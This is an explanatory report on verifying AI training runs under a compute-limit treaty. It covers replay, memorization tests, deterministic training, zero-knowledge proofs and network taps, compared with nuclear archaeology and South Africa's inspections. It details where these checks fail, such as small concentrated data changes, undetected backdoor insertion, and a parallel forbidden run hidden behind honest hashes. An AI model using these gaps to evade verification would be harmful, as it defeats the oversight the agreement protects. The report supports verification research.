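These additions were large in absolute terms. Each GPT-2 segment covers about 490 million tokens, so a 5 per cent addition is roughly 25 million tokens. A verifier can use a visible jump in the weights to find a large addition in one place. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that their method cannot detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

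The tests were better at detecting invented checkpoints. In a record spliced together from two GPT-2 runs, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data used before it. When Choi and colleagues replaced part of a run with artificial checkpoints, the loss curve could still look smooth, but the expected memorization pattern was missing.

### What the 1.3 per cent covers

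Choi and colleagues estimate that the verifier's loss calculations add as little as 1.3 per cent to the original training compute. For each training segment, the verifier calculates losses on four samples, each equal to 1 per cent of the segment's data. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the compute of training on the same data, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3 per cent.

That figure leaves out re-execution, the only one of their tests that can confirm a suspicion. Re-executing one of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add another 5.6 per cent, bringing the total to nearly 7 per cent. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the computation needed to re-execute each segment but would take more storage.

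### How far the 2023 results extend

The models in these experiments were very small. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 150,000 times less than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Memorization became clearer as the models grew, which is encouraging, but a trend up to a billion weights is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

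The verifier also had full access to the data, code and checkpoints. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer might give the verifier only hashes and reveal the files themselves on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, but they did not build this. The verifier would also need hardware that can reproduce segments of the run.

The researchers chose which falsifications to test, and they acknowledge that a combination might defeat tests that catch each one separately. They did not determine how to set some of the thresholds, so the experiments do not show how often a working system would accuse honest developers. The results justify using the tests to choose which segments of training to rerun, but not treating a record that passes as proven.

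### Replaying random updates

Liu and Sharma addressed the problem of added data by replaying a random 1 per cent of updates. In tests, they substituted, added and removed training text, and their system detected all three at close to the rates their theory predicted. It was nearly certain to detect tampering at the levels that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model. In the same comparison, the 2023 memorization test did not reliably detect additions, as its inventors had also found. The new system increased memory use by at most 11 per cent.

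These results depend on how the developer distributes the false data. Liu and Sharma spread it evenly across the run. At their replay rate, a developer who alters only ten updates has about a 10 per cent chance of being caught.

### Exact replay on different hardware

Another line of research tries to eliminate reproduction error, so that the verifier can compare hashes and needs no tolerance.

The most complete demonstration is a language model with 1.61 billion weights from the company Gensyn. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 Nvidia H100 chips over about four weeks. Their software fixes the order of every sum, the random numbers and the sequence of the data, regardless of how many chips share the work. They released the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia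 chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and check for an exact match.

This precision made training 5.2 times slower than with standard software on 48 chips, and 6.8 times slower on eight. Sampling a few of the 80,957 steps could still miss a small change, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to cover the whole run between them. This is possible because everything is public, but a government protecting a secret model could not invite volunteers. The run used roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty starts to require reporting.

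*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computation needed for exact replay of training that uses a four-bit number format. Products of such short numbers often fit into the chip's running total without rounding, and a sum without rounding is the same in any order. The software checks where this holds and recomputes the other results exactly. In a 200-step test, an 8-billion-weight model went through identical states on AMD and Nvidia chips. For models of 8 to 14 billion weights on AMD chips, each step took 12 to 61 per cent longer with large inputs and up to 77 per cent longer with smaller ones. Exact results do not drift apart over time, so a short test is more informative than it would be for approximate re-execution, but 200 steps may not include every situation that arises in a run of several months.

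At the largest scale, developers have mainly achieved repeatability on their own systems. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as fully deterministic. Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of only 2 per cent for Megatron Core, a training library that gives identical results when the chips and the division of work stay the same. Developers also have commercial reasons to want repeatability. In *OpGuard*, a project involving ByteDance, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare runs bit by bit to find faults in large-scale training. But a verifier using different chips from the developer's needs results that match across both, which is harder to achieve.

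Two papers describe ways to shift some of this burden away from the developer. *Hawkeye* (2026) explores reproducing a graphics chip's numerical behaviour on other hardware, so that the verifier adapts to the developer's machines. In *Verde* (2025), several parties carry out the same training, and if their results differ, a referee settles the dispute by narrowing it to a small part of the computation. This takes at least twice as much computation in total as the original run, though less than ten times as much, and every party needs the data. The method could therefore suit companies buying computing power better than it suits rival states.

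### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning complicates both early commitment and re-execution. Developers often use one program to generate the model's attempts and another to train on them. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same word because they divide up the arithmetic differently. A verifier then has to reproduce both programs, including any differences between their probabilities.

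A training run can be repeated exactly on a small scale. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a software documentation page, gives settings and a script for a repeatable reinforcement-learning run on a model with half a billion weights. It includes no test with falsified records or with chips from different manufacturers.

Memorization may also be a weaker signal in this kind of training. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that a task the model already handles well often produces little further learning, so it changes the weights only slightly. An auditor could find no evidence of such a task even though the developer had used it.

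None of these experiments tested whether a verifier could catch a false record of a large reinforcement-learning run. The draft treaty sets a separate limit on post-training, where developers use reinforcement learning heavily. Checks on that limit would therefore have much less experimental support than checks on ordinary training on text.

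## Designs for recording the largest training runs, and their estimated cost

Re-execution, memorization tests and exact replay all rely on files that the developer supplies, so they cannot show that the declared machines did the work. A developer could finish a harmless run on one cluster, then publish its hashes step by step over several months while a second, declared cluster trained a forbidden model. The hashes would all arrive on time, and every segment the verifier re-executed would match.

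To rule this out, the verifier needs a device outside the developer's control that records evidence of the computation. One option is a network tap. Developers split the largest models across many machines, which exchange numbers throughout training, and a tap can copy or hash this traffic. The numbers depend on the model and the data, so traffic from a forbidden run would not match the record of a harmless one.

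Two proposals from 2026 rely on network taps. Nobody has built either system in full, so most of their cost figures are estimates.

### Committing to a run and recording its traffic

The more detailed design comes from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. It covers dense pre-training, the initial training of a model that uses all its weights for every token. Before training starts, the developer publishes

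h = H( H(spec) ∥ R(data) ∥ R(W₀) )

where H is a hash, R is the top hash of a Merkle tree, W₀ is the starting weights and ∥ means joining the values together. The specification (spec) describes one complete training step in machine-readable form, down to the number formats and the order in which the chips add numbers. It stays private, and the auditor holds only its hash.

The auditor then picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer must run one training step on them and prove that the result follows from the specification. Because the developer could not have prepared the answer in advance, this first proof shows that a working system backs the commitment.

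During the run, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights in 126 layers, these values total about 35 gigabytes per step for a batch of 2,048 tokens. A chain of hashes fixes the order of the steps. The auditor's tap separately hashes the traffic between machines.

Suppose machine 1 holds an input of 2 and a weight of 3, and sends their product, 6, to machine 2. The developer's hashes cover the 2, the 3 and the 6, and the tap's hash covers the message. If the auditor challenges this step, the developer must prove that the committed input times the committed weight equals the committed output, and that the message contained the same output. A developer who committed to 6 when the machine sent 9 would fail the second part of the proof, even though 2 × 3 = 6 is correct.

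The same records can enforce a limit on compute. Each proof carries a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ F_max,

where F_step is the number of operations in one step of the committed specification. A developer who wanted to exceed the limit would have to use a larger model, more steps or more data than declared. The weights of a wider model would not fit the committed Merkle tree, and extra steps would produce extra rounds of traffic for the tap to count. If the developer trained on α times the declared data, only 1/α of the steps would use declared items, so Q random checks would find the excess with probability

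P = 1 − α^(−Q).

Seven checks are enough for a 99 per cent chance of catching a developer who used twice as much data as declared, and 49 are enough if the developer used 10 per cent more than declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit this way costs $15,000 to $25,000 per run. The checks cover only the machines the auditor has tapped.

### Proving a calculation without showing it

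In the example with 2, 3 and 6, an auditor who saw the three numbers could check the multiplication. In a real training run, the numbers are the developer's weights and data, and a zero-knowledge proof would let the auditor confirm the result without seeing them.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer writes the calculation as a list of small equations, such as x · w = y, and commits to the hidden values. A program then produces a short proof that those values satisfy every equation, and a false proof would almost certainly fail the check. Checking takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing the proof is slow because it must cover every intermediate value and uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. Proving one step of light fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory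 in total, although the program can work through it one layer at a time.

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. When the numbers are exact whole numbers, a verifier can check a product with a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm. To check that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random column of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the claimed product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 2), then B × r is (17, 23), and multiplying that by A gives (63, 143). C × r is also (63, 143), so C passes the check. For matrices 16,384 numbers wide, the check takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than recalculating the product.

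AI chips round their results, however, and rounding happens at different points on the two sides of the comparison, so a correct product could fail. Earlier systems avoided this by converting the model to whole numbers, but their proofs then covered a slightly different calculation from the one the chips had performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the rounded calculation itself, which takes about 90 small equations for each multiplication and addition. Checking every entry in one matrix product in a single layer would take about 5 × 10¹³ equations, or nearly 14 hours at the billion equations a second they assume for 1,024 chips. They would instead check 4,605 random entries, which would take about seven seconds.

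If 1 per cent of the entries are false, the probability that a sample of this size misses them all is about 10⁻²⁰. The probability rises to 1 per cent if 0.1 per cent of the entries are false, and to 63 per cent if 0.01 per cent are false. The auditor also has to pick the right step, so the design, like ordinary re-execution, is weak against small, concentrated changes.

### Estimated costs for a model with 405 billion weights

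Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run.

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeatability | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight Nvidia H100 chips |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for software not yet optimised |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Calculated: 81 TB |
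| Challenges and proofs | About 0.3% | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |

Exact repeatability is the largest item in the estimate and the only one measured over a full training step. The overhead was 1.6 per cent with passages of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent with 4,096 and 8.2 per cent with 8,192. It comes mainly from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, so the overhead could be higher for developers who train on longer passages.

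The measurement also used a simple way of dividing the model among chips, whereas large runs often split individual layers across the chips in one machine as well. For these runs, the settings in Nvidia's standard software that make large sums repeatable reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the milder setting could add 6 to 10 per cent to the time per step, and propose custom software to avoid most of this slowdown.

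Even so, these overheads are far below the 5.2-fold slowdown in Gensyn's OPEN-1B run, which had to be repeatable on different makes of chip. Peigné-Lefebvre's team requires runs to be repeatable only on the developer's own type of chip, and writes that chip's rounding rules into the proof system. Engineers would currently have to write these rules in by hand for each chip design.

The storage figure covers very little of the run. One copy of the weights takes 810 GB, so 100 copies take 81 TB. The estimate assumes that each step takes about one second, so 100 steps last less than two minutes. To answer a challenge about an earlier step, the developer would have to rebuild that step from an ordinary checkpoint. Keeping the weights from every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81,000 TB.

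The cost of proofs depends on what the auditor wants to check. Checking one operation would cost about $12, and checking a full step, including the backward calculation of gradients, about $14,000. The 0.3 per cent in the table assumes 10,000 single-operation checks and ten full-step checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also consider a harder case, in which the auditor looks for any departure from the declared procedure. This would take 500 to 1,000 random full-step checks and cost $7 million to $14 million, or 7 to 14 per cent of the training budget. They warn that all these figures assume a proving speed that may be optimistic.

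### Why another estimate is 500,000 times the cost of training

Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. A $100 million run would then cost about $50 trillion.

Peigné-Lefebvre's team accepts this figure as fair for existing systems, which prove all the arithmetic. The new design costs less mainly because it proves only a small part of the arithmetic. The developer's chips do the training as usual and record hashes, and the proof system handles only the values that the auditor later selects. Proving each of 100,000 steps at $14,000 per step would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the cost of the run, and would still check only a sample of each matrix product. The 500,000-fold figure therefore applies to proving the whole calculation with near-certainty, while the 2 to 10 per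 cent covers a complete set of hashes and a good chance of catching large deviations.

Existing systems also handle much smaller models. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, for networks with tens of millions of weights. The systems that Xia and colleagues review handle models of 3 to 13 billion weights, but only for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

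A type of proof that requires less computation shows only that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The computation required does not grow with the number of training steps, but the proof does not show how the developer produced the checkpoint, which is what a training declaration is meant to describe.

Another drawback of proofs of training is that they usually reveal the developer's training procedure, because the public checking program contains it (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025). The private specification in the 2026 design is meant to prevent this.

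Independent assessments from the second half of 2026 are more cautious about how soon such proofs could work at scale. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors working on the easier task of proving a model's outputs. It found no product from any of them and concluded that the cost of proofs still prevented their use with the largest models. In November, Xia and colleagues measured six proof programs and found that the slowest operation depended on the program and the length of the input. A chip that speeds up one operation therefore might not make the whole proof much faster.

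### What the 36-month forecast depends on

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forecast a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They list 13 open problems and say the date depends on three of them.

The riskiest part is proving the backward calculation. Nobody has done this for a full language model in the rounded arithmetic that chips use, and the first target is a model with only a million weights. If it is impossible, the protocol's designers say, the protocol will need a redesign.

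The other two are engineering problems. One is to make attention repeatable with less than 5 per cent overhead, and the other is to match the bytes on the network to the numbers in the training record. Nvidia's communication software arranges those bytes differently depending on its settings, and some messages contain partial sums, so a hash from a network tap is of little use until developers adopt a fixed format.

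The tap would have to hash at least 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second, but Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, hashes only about 10 GB a second. A card of this kind could serve early users, but the auditor would have to trust its maker and its firmware. The design calls for a separate device owned by the auditor if the adversary is a well-resourced government.

Rare hardware faults complicate exact matching. Chips sometimes corrupt a number without reporting an error, and a run of ten million chip-hours might contain 100 to 1,000 such faults. Each could look like tampering, and a dishonest developer could try to hide real tampering among them.

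The design also excludes much of what developers now do:

- **Mixture-of-experts models** send each token through only a few parts of the network, and the choice depends on the data. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are examples. The developer would also have to commit to every routing choice.
- **Reinforcement learning** would come later, starting with tasks that have fixed rules for rewards, such as code that either passes its tests or fails.
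- **Training across several data centres** uses network links that different organisations may control, so one auditor might not be able to tap them all.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard these as extensions that would not require a new design. But they acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important to the most capable systems. A proof of concept that covers only dense pre-training, even if delivered on time, could therefore leave out most of the runs an agreement was written to control.

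### Capturing evidence first and examining it later

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya aims to design a system that states could install in weeks or months. It would use existing types of hardware and would not have to wait for zero-knowledge proofs to mature. It should cost less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These figures are targets for what governments and companies might accept, and they are not directly comparable with percentages of a training budget.

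The taps in this design are as simple as possible. They hash groups of network packets without interpreting the contents, and nobody can reprogram them. Each signed hash travels down an optical fibre that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive the same value. The prover recalculates the hash to check that the tap has sent nothing else. The verifier holds only the hashes, while the prover keeps the plain data, or a way to regenerate it, and writes a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.

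The records can be examined much later. The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the prover's own facility. The prover trusts one of these computers, the verifier another and a third party the third. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the agreed rules. The computers release a result only if all three agree. Because the hashes remain valid, the verifier can re-examine old records with better analysis software, so a prover who cheats may be caught by methods that do not exist yet.

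Repeating AI computations takes fast chips, and either side might suspect that the other has tampered with them. Cankaya would therefore give the fast chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer. A much simpler trusted device would then compare the chip's answer with the prover's. A compromised chip could still produce a wrong result, but it could not copy the prover's answer.

The design also takes a cheaper approach to exact repeatability. The prover avoids operations whose order depends on timing, and logs the chip type, software versions, batch size and how the work was divided. With this information, other hardware can reproduce the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this for running a model with 4 billion weights, but not for training one.

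One rule the system is meant to support would require developers to commit every checkpoint, and the training data used between checkpoints, to at least one independent body. But the design is better suited to monitoring the use of models than their training. When a model answers questions, a tap can record the text going in and out of a group of a few hundred chips. During training, the important traffic flows between the chips, at far higher speeds. At 100 GB a second, a single tap would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. The verifier would have to either treat the whole training cluster as one unit and tap only its outer connections, or record random samples of the internal traffic. The engineering firm Amodo Design is testing whether simple optical splitters work at these speeds.

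Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option for the examination stage, and calculates that even today's slow proofs could be useful for checking a model's answers. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers broke the rules. But the paper lists reproducing chip rounding exactly inside a proof as an open problem, and Peigné-Lefebvre's forecast depends on solving it.

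The two proposals also differ on what an agreement should measure. Peigné-Lefebvre first applies the design to a limit on total compute. Cankaya expects total compute to be too little information to judge compliance, and wants evidence that identifies every computation. An agreement that only capped total compute, for example at 10²⁴ FLOP, would not need that much detail, but one that also restricted training methods or data probably would.

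### Taps compared with security features inside chips

A third approach is to have the AI chips produce the evidence themselves. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would start only with approved control software and then sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model. This gives the clearest view of the computation, because an outside device has to infer what a chip did from its traffic or power use and can make mistakes.

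The disadvantage is that the verifier has to trust the chip. The prover owns it, a company in a rival state may have designed it, and the verifier usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker's team estimates that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps would avoid that expense, and their makers can put security ahead of speed.

Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to chips that two rival states could both trust, noting that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

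Taps reduce the need for trusted chips but do not eliminate it, because in Peigné-Lefebvre's design they record traffic between machines but not among the chips inside each one. According to Baker and colleagues, tapping those internal links would mean modifying some of the most advanced and proprietary parts of the hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a protected hashing program on the AI chips instead, but Nvidia's current security features don't provide the access or speed this requires.

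## What nuclear archaeology can and cannot confirm about declared histories

Network taps and chip logs can record only the training that happens after their installation. Inspectors would have to reconstruct earlier training from whatever evidence remained. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem since the early 1990s. To help them, physicists have developed nuclear archaeology, which uses physical traces, waste and old operating records to estimate how much weapons material a country has produced.

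### Why the opening account matters

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), and making these materials is the hardest part of building a bomb. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons must therefore tell the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where it is. Arms-control researchers call such an initial account a baseline declaration.

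Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, recommended asking for a full production history as well as a total. For a reactor, this would include the fuel that went in and came out, the power level, and the flow and temperature of the coolant. Inspectors could compare the history with records of uranium mining, purchases and electricity use. The basic calculation is

expected stock = amount produced − amount removed

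where removals include material lost to waste or used in weapons tests.

Suppose a state made 560 kg of plutonium, lost 30 kg to waste and has 530 kg left. It hides 30 kg, then declares that it made 530 kg, lost 30 kg and has 500 kg. Inspectors could weigh the declared store every year and find 500 kg each time. The state could instead hide the same 30 kg by reporting its production truthfully and claiming that it lost 60 kg to waste. Göttsche (2024), in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, warns that checks on production alone would miss this second method.

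Honest governments also struggle to draw up an accurate account. Göttsche reports that in 2009 the United States had 2.4 tonnes less plutonium than its records implied, and that it is unclear whether the missing material ever existed. In 1996, American officials estimated that 3.4 tonnes of plutonium had gone into waste, but later assessments put the figure at 12.7 tonnes, more than a tenth of the country's total production. Britain destroyed many of its early records, and some of the surviving figures lack units.

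### Traces inside a reactor

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays twice over a few days. Other neutrons hit permanent parts of the reactor, such as graphite blocks or steel supports, and turn trace elements in them into radioactive isotopes. If an isotope decays slowly enough, its concentration shows how many neutrons have passed through that spot over the reactor's life.

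Fetter looked for isotopes that last at least 100 years, do not occur naturally in significant amounts, and could not have leaked from the fuel. Only ten met all the conditions. Calcium-41 and nickel-59 were the best choices for graphite, and nickel-59 and nickel-63 for steel. Carbon-14 is less suitable for graphite because it forms from tiny and varying amounts of nitrogen as well as from the carbon itself.

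The method has four steps:

1. Inspectors take samples from several dozen points in the reactor core.
2. A laboratory measures what share of the original element has become the radioactive isotope.
3. Inspectors divide that share by the element's cross-section, a measure of how readily it absorbs neutrons. The result is the fluence, the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre.
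4. A computer model of the reactor converts the fluence at the sampled points into an estimate of all the plutonium made.

For example, suppose one calcium-40 atom in a thousand has become calcium-41. The cross-section of calcium-40 is 0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ cm², so the fluence is

0.001 / (0.41 × 10⁻²⁴) ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ neutrons per cm².

About 10¹³ neutrons pass through each square centimetre of a typical graphite reactor every second, so reaching this fluence would take nearly eight years at full power. An operator who had declared only four years of operation would have to explain the discrepancy.

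Fetter expected the final estimate of plutonium to be accurate to about 10 per cent. Laboratories can measure the isotopes to within a few per cent, but uncertainties about the reactor's design and operation, and in the computer model, add to the error. The method also cannot establish what the neutrons produced. Some reactors, mainly those that use heavy water, have made both plutonium and tritium, another weapons material.

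Later researchers improved the method by measuring the ratio between stable isotopes of an impurity such as titanium. The ratio does not depend on how much of the impurity the graphite originally contained. According to the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), this could reduce the error to as little as 2 per cent if physicists measure the relevant cross-sections more accurately. *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors* (Gasner and Glaser, 2011) calls isotope ratios in graphite the best-established example of nuclear archaeology. *Forensic Measurements for Nuclear Archaeology* describes how British and American scientists tried the approach in the 1990s on samples from Britain's Trawsfynydd reactor.

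### Traces at an enrichment plant

Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant splits it into a product with more uranium-235 and leftovers, called tails, with less. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 2 and 4 per cent, while weapons typically use 93 per cent. A state that had made weapons uranium could claim to have made reactor fuel, and inspectors could not disprove the claim from the amount of tails. Fetter calculated that making either 5.5 kg of weapons uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel could leave 1,000 kg of tails.

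Fetter's solution was to measure a rarer isotope, uranium-234. It is lighter than uranium-235, so the plant removes it even more effectively. Weapons uranium has to pass through more stages of separation, which leaves less uranium-234 in the tails. Fetter calculated that tails with 0.2 per cent uranium-235 would contain 7.19 parts per million of uranium-234 if the plant had produced 3 per cent fuel, and 6.41 if it had produced 90 per cent uranium.

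A laboratory can easily detect that 11 per cent difference. However, the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent, so inspectors also need to know the composition of the uranium fed into the plant. A plant that made both products at once would leave tails with an intermediate value, which could fit several different histories.

Inspectors can also date the tails. Uranium-235 slowly decays into protactinium-231, which fresh tails do not contain. Each decade adds about one atom of protactinium for every 100 million atoms of uranium-235, so a sample with three per 100 million is about 30 years old. If a state falsified its production records, the false dates would have to match the measured ages of its remaining tails.

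All of this depends on having the tails. A state could hide the containers from a secret campaign, although Fetter estimated that concealing a tenth of American HEU production would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes of depleted uranium. The American stock fills some 60,000 steel cylinders, and the National Research Council thought a full inventory would be too difficult and costly. It suggested measuring a random sample of numbered cylinders and comparing the results with the plant's records, much as a verifier would re-execute random segments of a training run.

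### How a percentage becomes a number of weapons

In *Reconstructing the History of Nuclear Programs*, Glaser (2019) puts the material needed for one fission bomb at 4 kg of plutonium or 12 kg of HEU. At that rate, a small percentage error in a large stock represents many weapons:

| Plutonium produced | Margin of error | Uncertain amount | Bombs at 4 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg | 2% | 10 kg | 2 |
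| 500 kg | 10% | 50 kg | 12 |
| 76.4 tonnes (graphite reactors at Hanford, United States) | 2% | 1.5 tonnes | About 380 |

A state could not safely hide an amount as large as the margin of error in inspectors' estimate of its stock. The National Research Council gives the example of a 100-tonne stock that inspectors can estimate to within 2 tonnes, with 95 per cent confidence. A state that hid 0.4 tonnes would escape statistical detection 94 per cent of the time. If it hid the full 2 tonnes, its chance of escaping would fall to about half, because the inspectors' estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

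The Council concluded that a state can confidently hide only about a fifth of the margin. For the United States and Russia, that would still be enough for several hundred weapons, and for Britain, France or China, enough for one or two dozen. These figures cover only the amount that could escape statistical detection, and a defector or a satellite image could still expose the rest of the plan.

### Combining records, measurements and waste

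Göttsche's 2024 article proposes an integrated approach, in which inspectors would combine production records, traces in closed plants, measurements of existing material, and estimates of what went into waste or weapons tests, instead of relying on one measurement. A state that wanted to falsify its history would need a story consistent with all of this evidence.

Göttsche tested part of the idea on an invented country that had produced plutonium in two campaigns, declared only the more recent one, and mixed the waste from both in one tank. The declared campaign took place 10 years before the inspection and made plutonium with 92 per cent plutonium-239. The secret one took place 30 years before the inspection and made plutonium with 96 per cent plutonium-239, which is better suited to weapons.

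The analysis used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs in the light of evidence:

p(history | waste) ∝ p(waste | history) × p(history)

The last term, called the prior, is how likely inspectors think a history is before they test the waste. Suppose they initially think one campaign and two campaigns are equally likely. If a waste sample like theirs would turn up 2 per cent of the time after one campaign and 8 per cent of the time after two, then two campaigns are now four times as likely as one, a probability of 80 per cent.

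In Göttsche's test, a computer simulated the waste from many possible histories and compared it with five isotopes in the tank. The analysis correctly recovered the date of each campaign and its burnup, the energy drawn from each kilogram of fuel. Including the truthful part of the declaration reduced the uncertainty about the secret campaign by roughly 30 to 50 per cent, so even an incomplete declaration can help inspectors find what it omits.

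Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025) ran a harder test in *Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, simulating waste from five or six reactor campaigns in a single tank. When they gave the analysis a false range for the burnup, the results clustered at the edge of the range nearest the true value. Inspectors who saw this would know that something was wrong with the declaration and whether the true burnup was higher or lower. The method could also distinguish five campaigns from six.

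The analysis was less successful at dating the waste, and its estimates of when each campaign took place were hardly more precise than the starting assumptions. The plutonium estimate also improved little. It was 81 ± 3 kg before the analysis, and afterwards it was 79 ± 2 kg in one scenario and 83 ± 3 kg in the other.

Both studies used simulated waste. In a 2026 conference abstract in the German Physical Society's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, Jung reported the first steps towards validating the method with real measurements. The analysis correctly reconstructed the operation of two reactors of different types from an existing database. Göttsche expected it to take at least another decade to develop and test the full set of methods.

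### South Africa after 1991

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then had to establish whether the country had declared all its enriched uranium. They began this work before the government admitted having had a weapons programme.

Treaty rules required states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The government gave inspectors accounts and operating logs from the pilot plant that had made the HEU, including records of its electricity use since 1980. The inspectors checked whether these records were consistent with each other, concentrating on periods when production had changed.

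The plant kept much poorer records for less valuable material. It had measured its HEU carefully but had no formal programme for checking its measurements of the tails, which managers considered almost worthless. When the inspectors compared the uranium-235 entering the plant with the amount leaving it, the totals did not match.

The tails mattered because of their quantity, which the National Research Council gives as 370 tonnes in about 600 cylinders. An error of 0.01 percentage points in their average uranium-235 content would amount to 37 kg, enough for three bombs at Glaser's figure of 12 kg of HEU each.

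Inspectors went back four times and examined thousands more records. They recalculated the plant's daily output over its whole life and studied technical reports on chemical losses specific to its design. This work substantially reduced the discrepancy. In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA judged it reasonable to conclude that the plant could have made only about as much HEU as South Africa had declared. The National Research Council puts the remaining uncertainty at less than 25 kg, or roughly 5 per cent of the declared stock.

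The inspectors measured some of the tails and confirmed that they held much more uranium-235 than the official accounts recorded. Measuring all the waste took several more years, and Göttsche says the inspectors did not state that they had fully accounted for the HEU until that work was finished.

Some gaps in South Africa's records were permanent. The country had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it supplied to the weapons programme, because officials regarded it as ordinary metal. It withheld shipping documents to protect the identity of foreign suppliers. By March 1993 it had also destroyed most of the programme's classified documents. Documents that help inspectors verify a weapons programme's history can also help someone build a bomb, and the inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining archive after three months, once they had settled any further questions.

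An accurate account of the nuclear material did not show its purpose. In 1992 the inspectors visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert and found a shed that the air force said it used as a workshop. They found no evidence of nuclear testing there. The following year they reported that South Africa had completed two nuclear test shafts at the site by 1977 and then abandoned it.

### Committing to a declaration and opening it in stages

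States may refuse to hand over a complete declaration at the start of an agreement, because it could show an enemy where to strike. But if they declare their sites one at a time, they can change the later entries to suit what inspectors have already found. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a cryptographic escrow to address both problems. Each state would commit to its whole declaration at the outset and reveal the contents in stages.

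Suppose a state has 40 sites. It writes an entry for each one, publishes a commitment to all 40, and opens five in the first year. Inspectors visit those five and compare what they find with the entries. If relations improve, the state opens more. If inspectors later find 12 warheads at a site whose entry lists 10, the state cannot replace the entry with a corrected one.

The National Research Council had suggested something similar in 2005 for the amount of material in each type of weapon. States would exchange this information in encrypted form and decode it only by mutual agreement, when a dispute arose or arsenals became small enough for the details to matter.

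The original declaration could still be false. The state could leave a 41st site off the list, and opening all 40 entries would not expose it. Inspectors would need physical evidence, intelligence or whistleblowers to test whether the list was complete. The state could also refuse to open the remaining entries.

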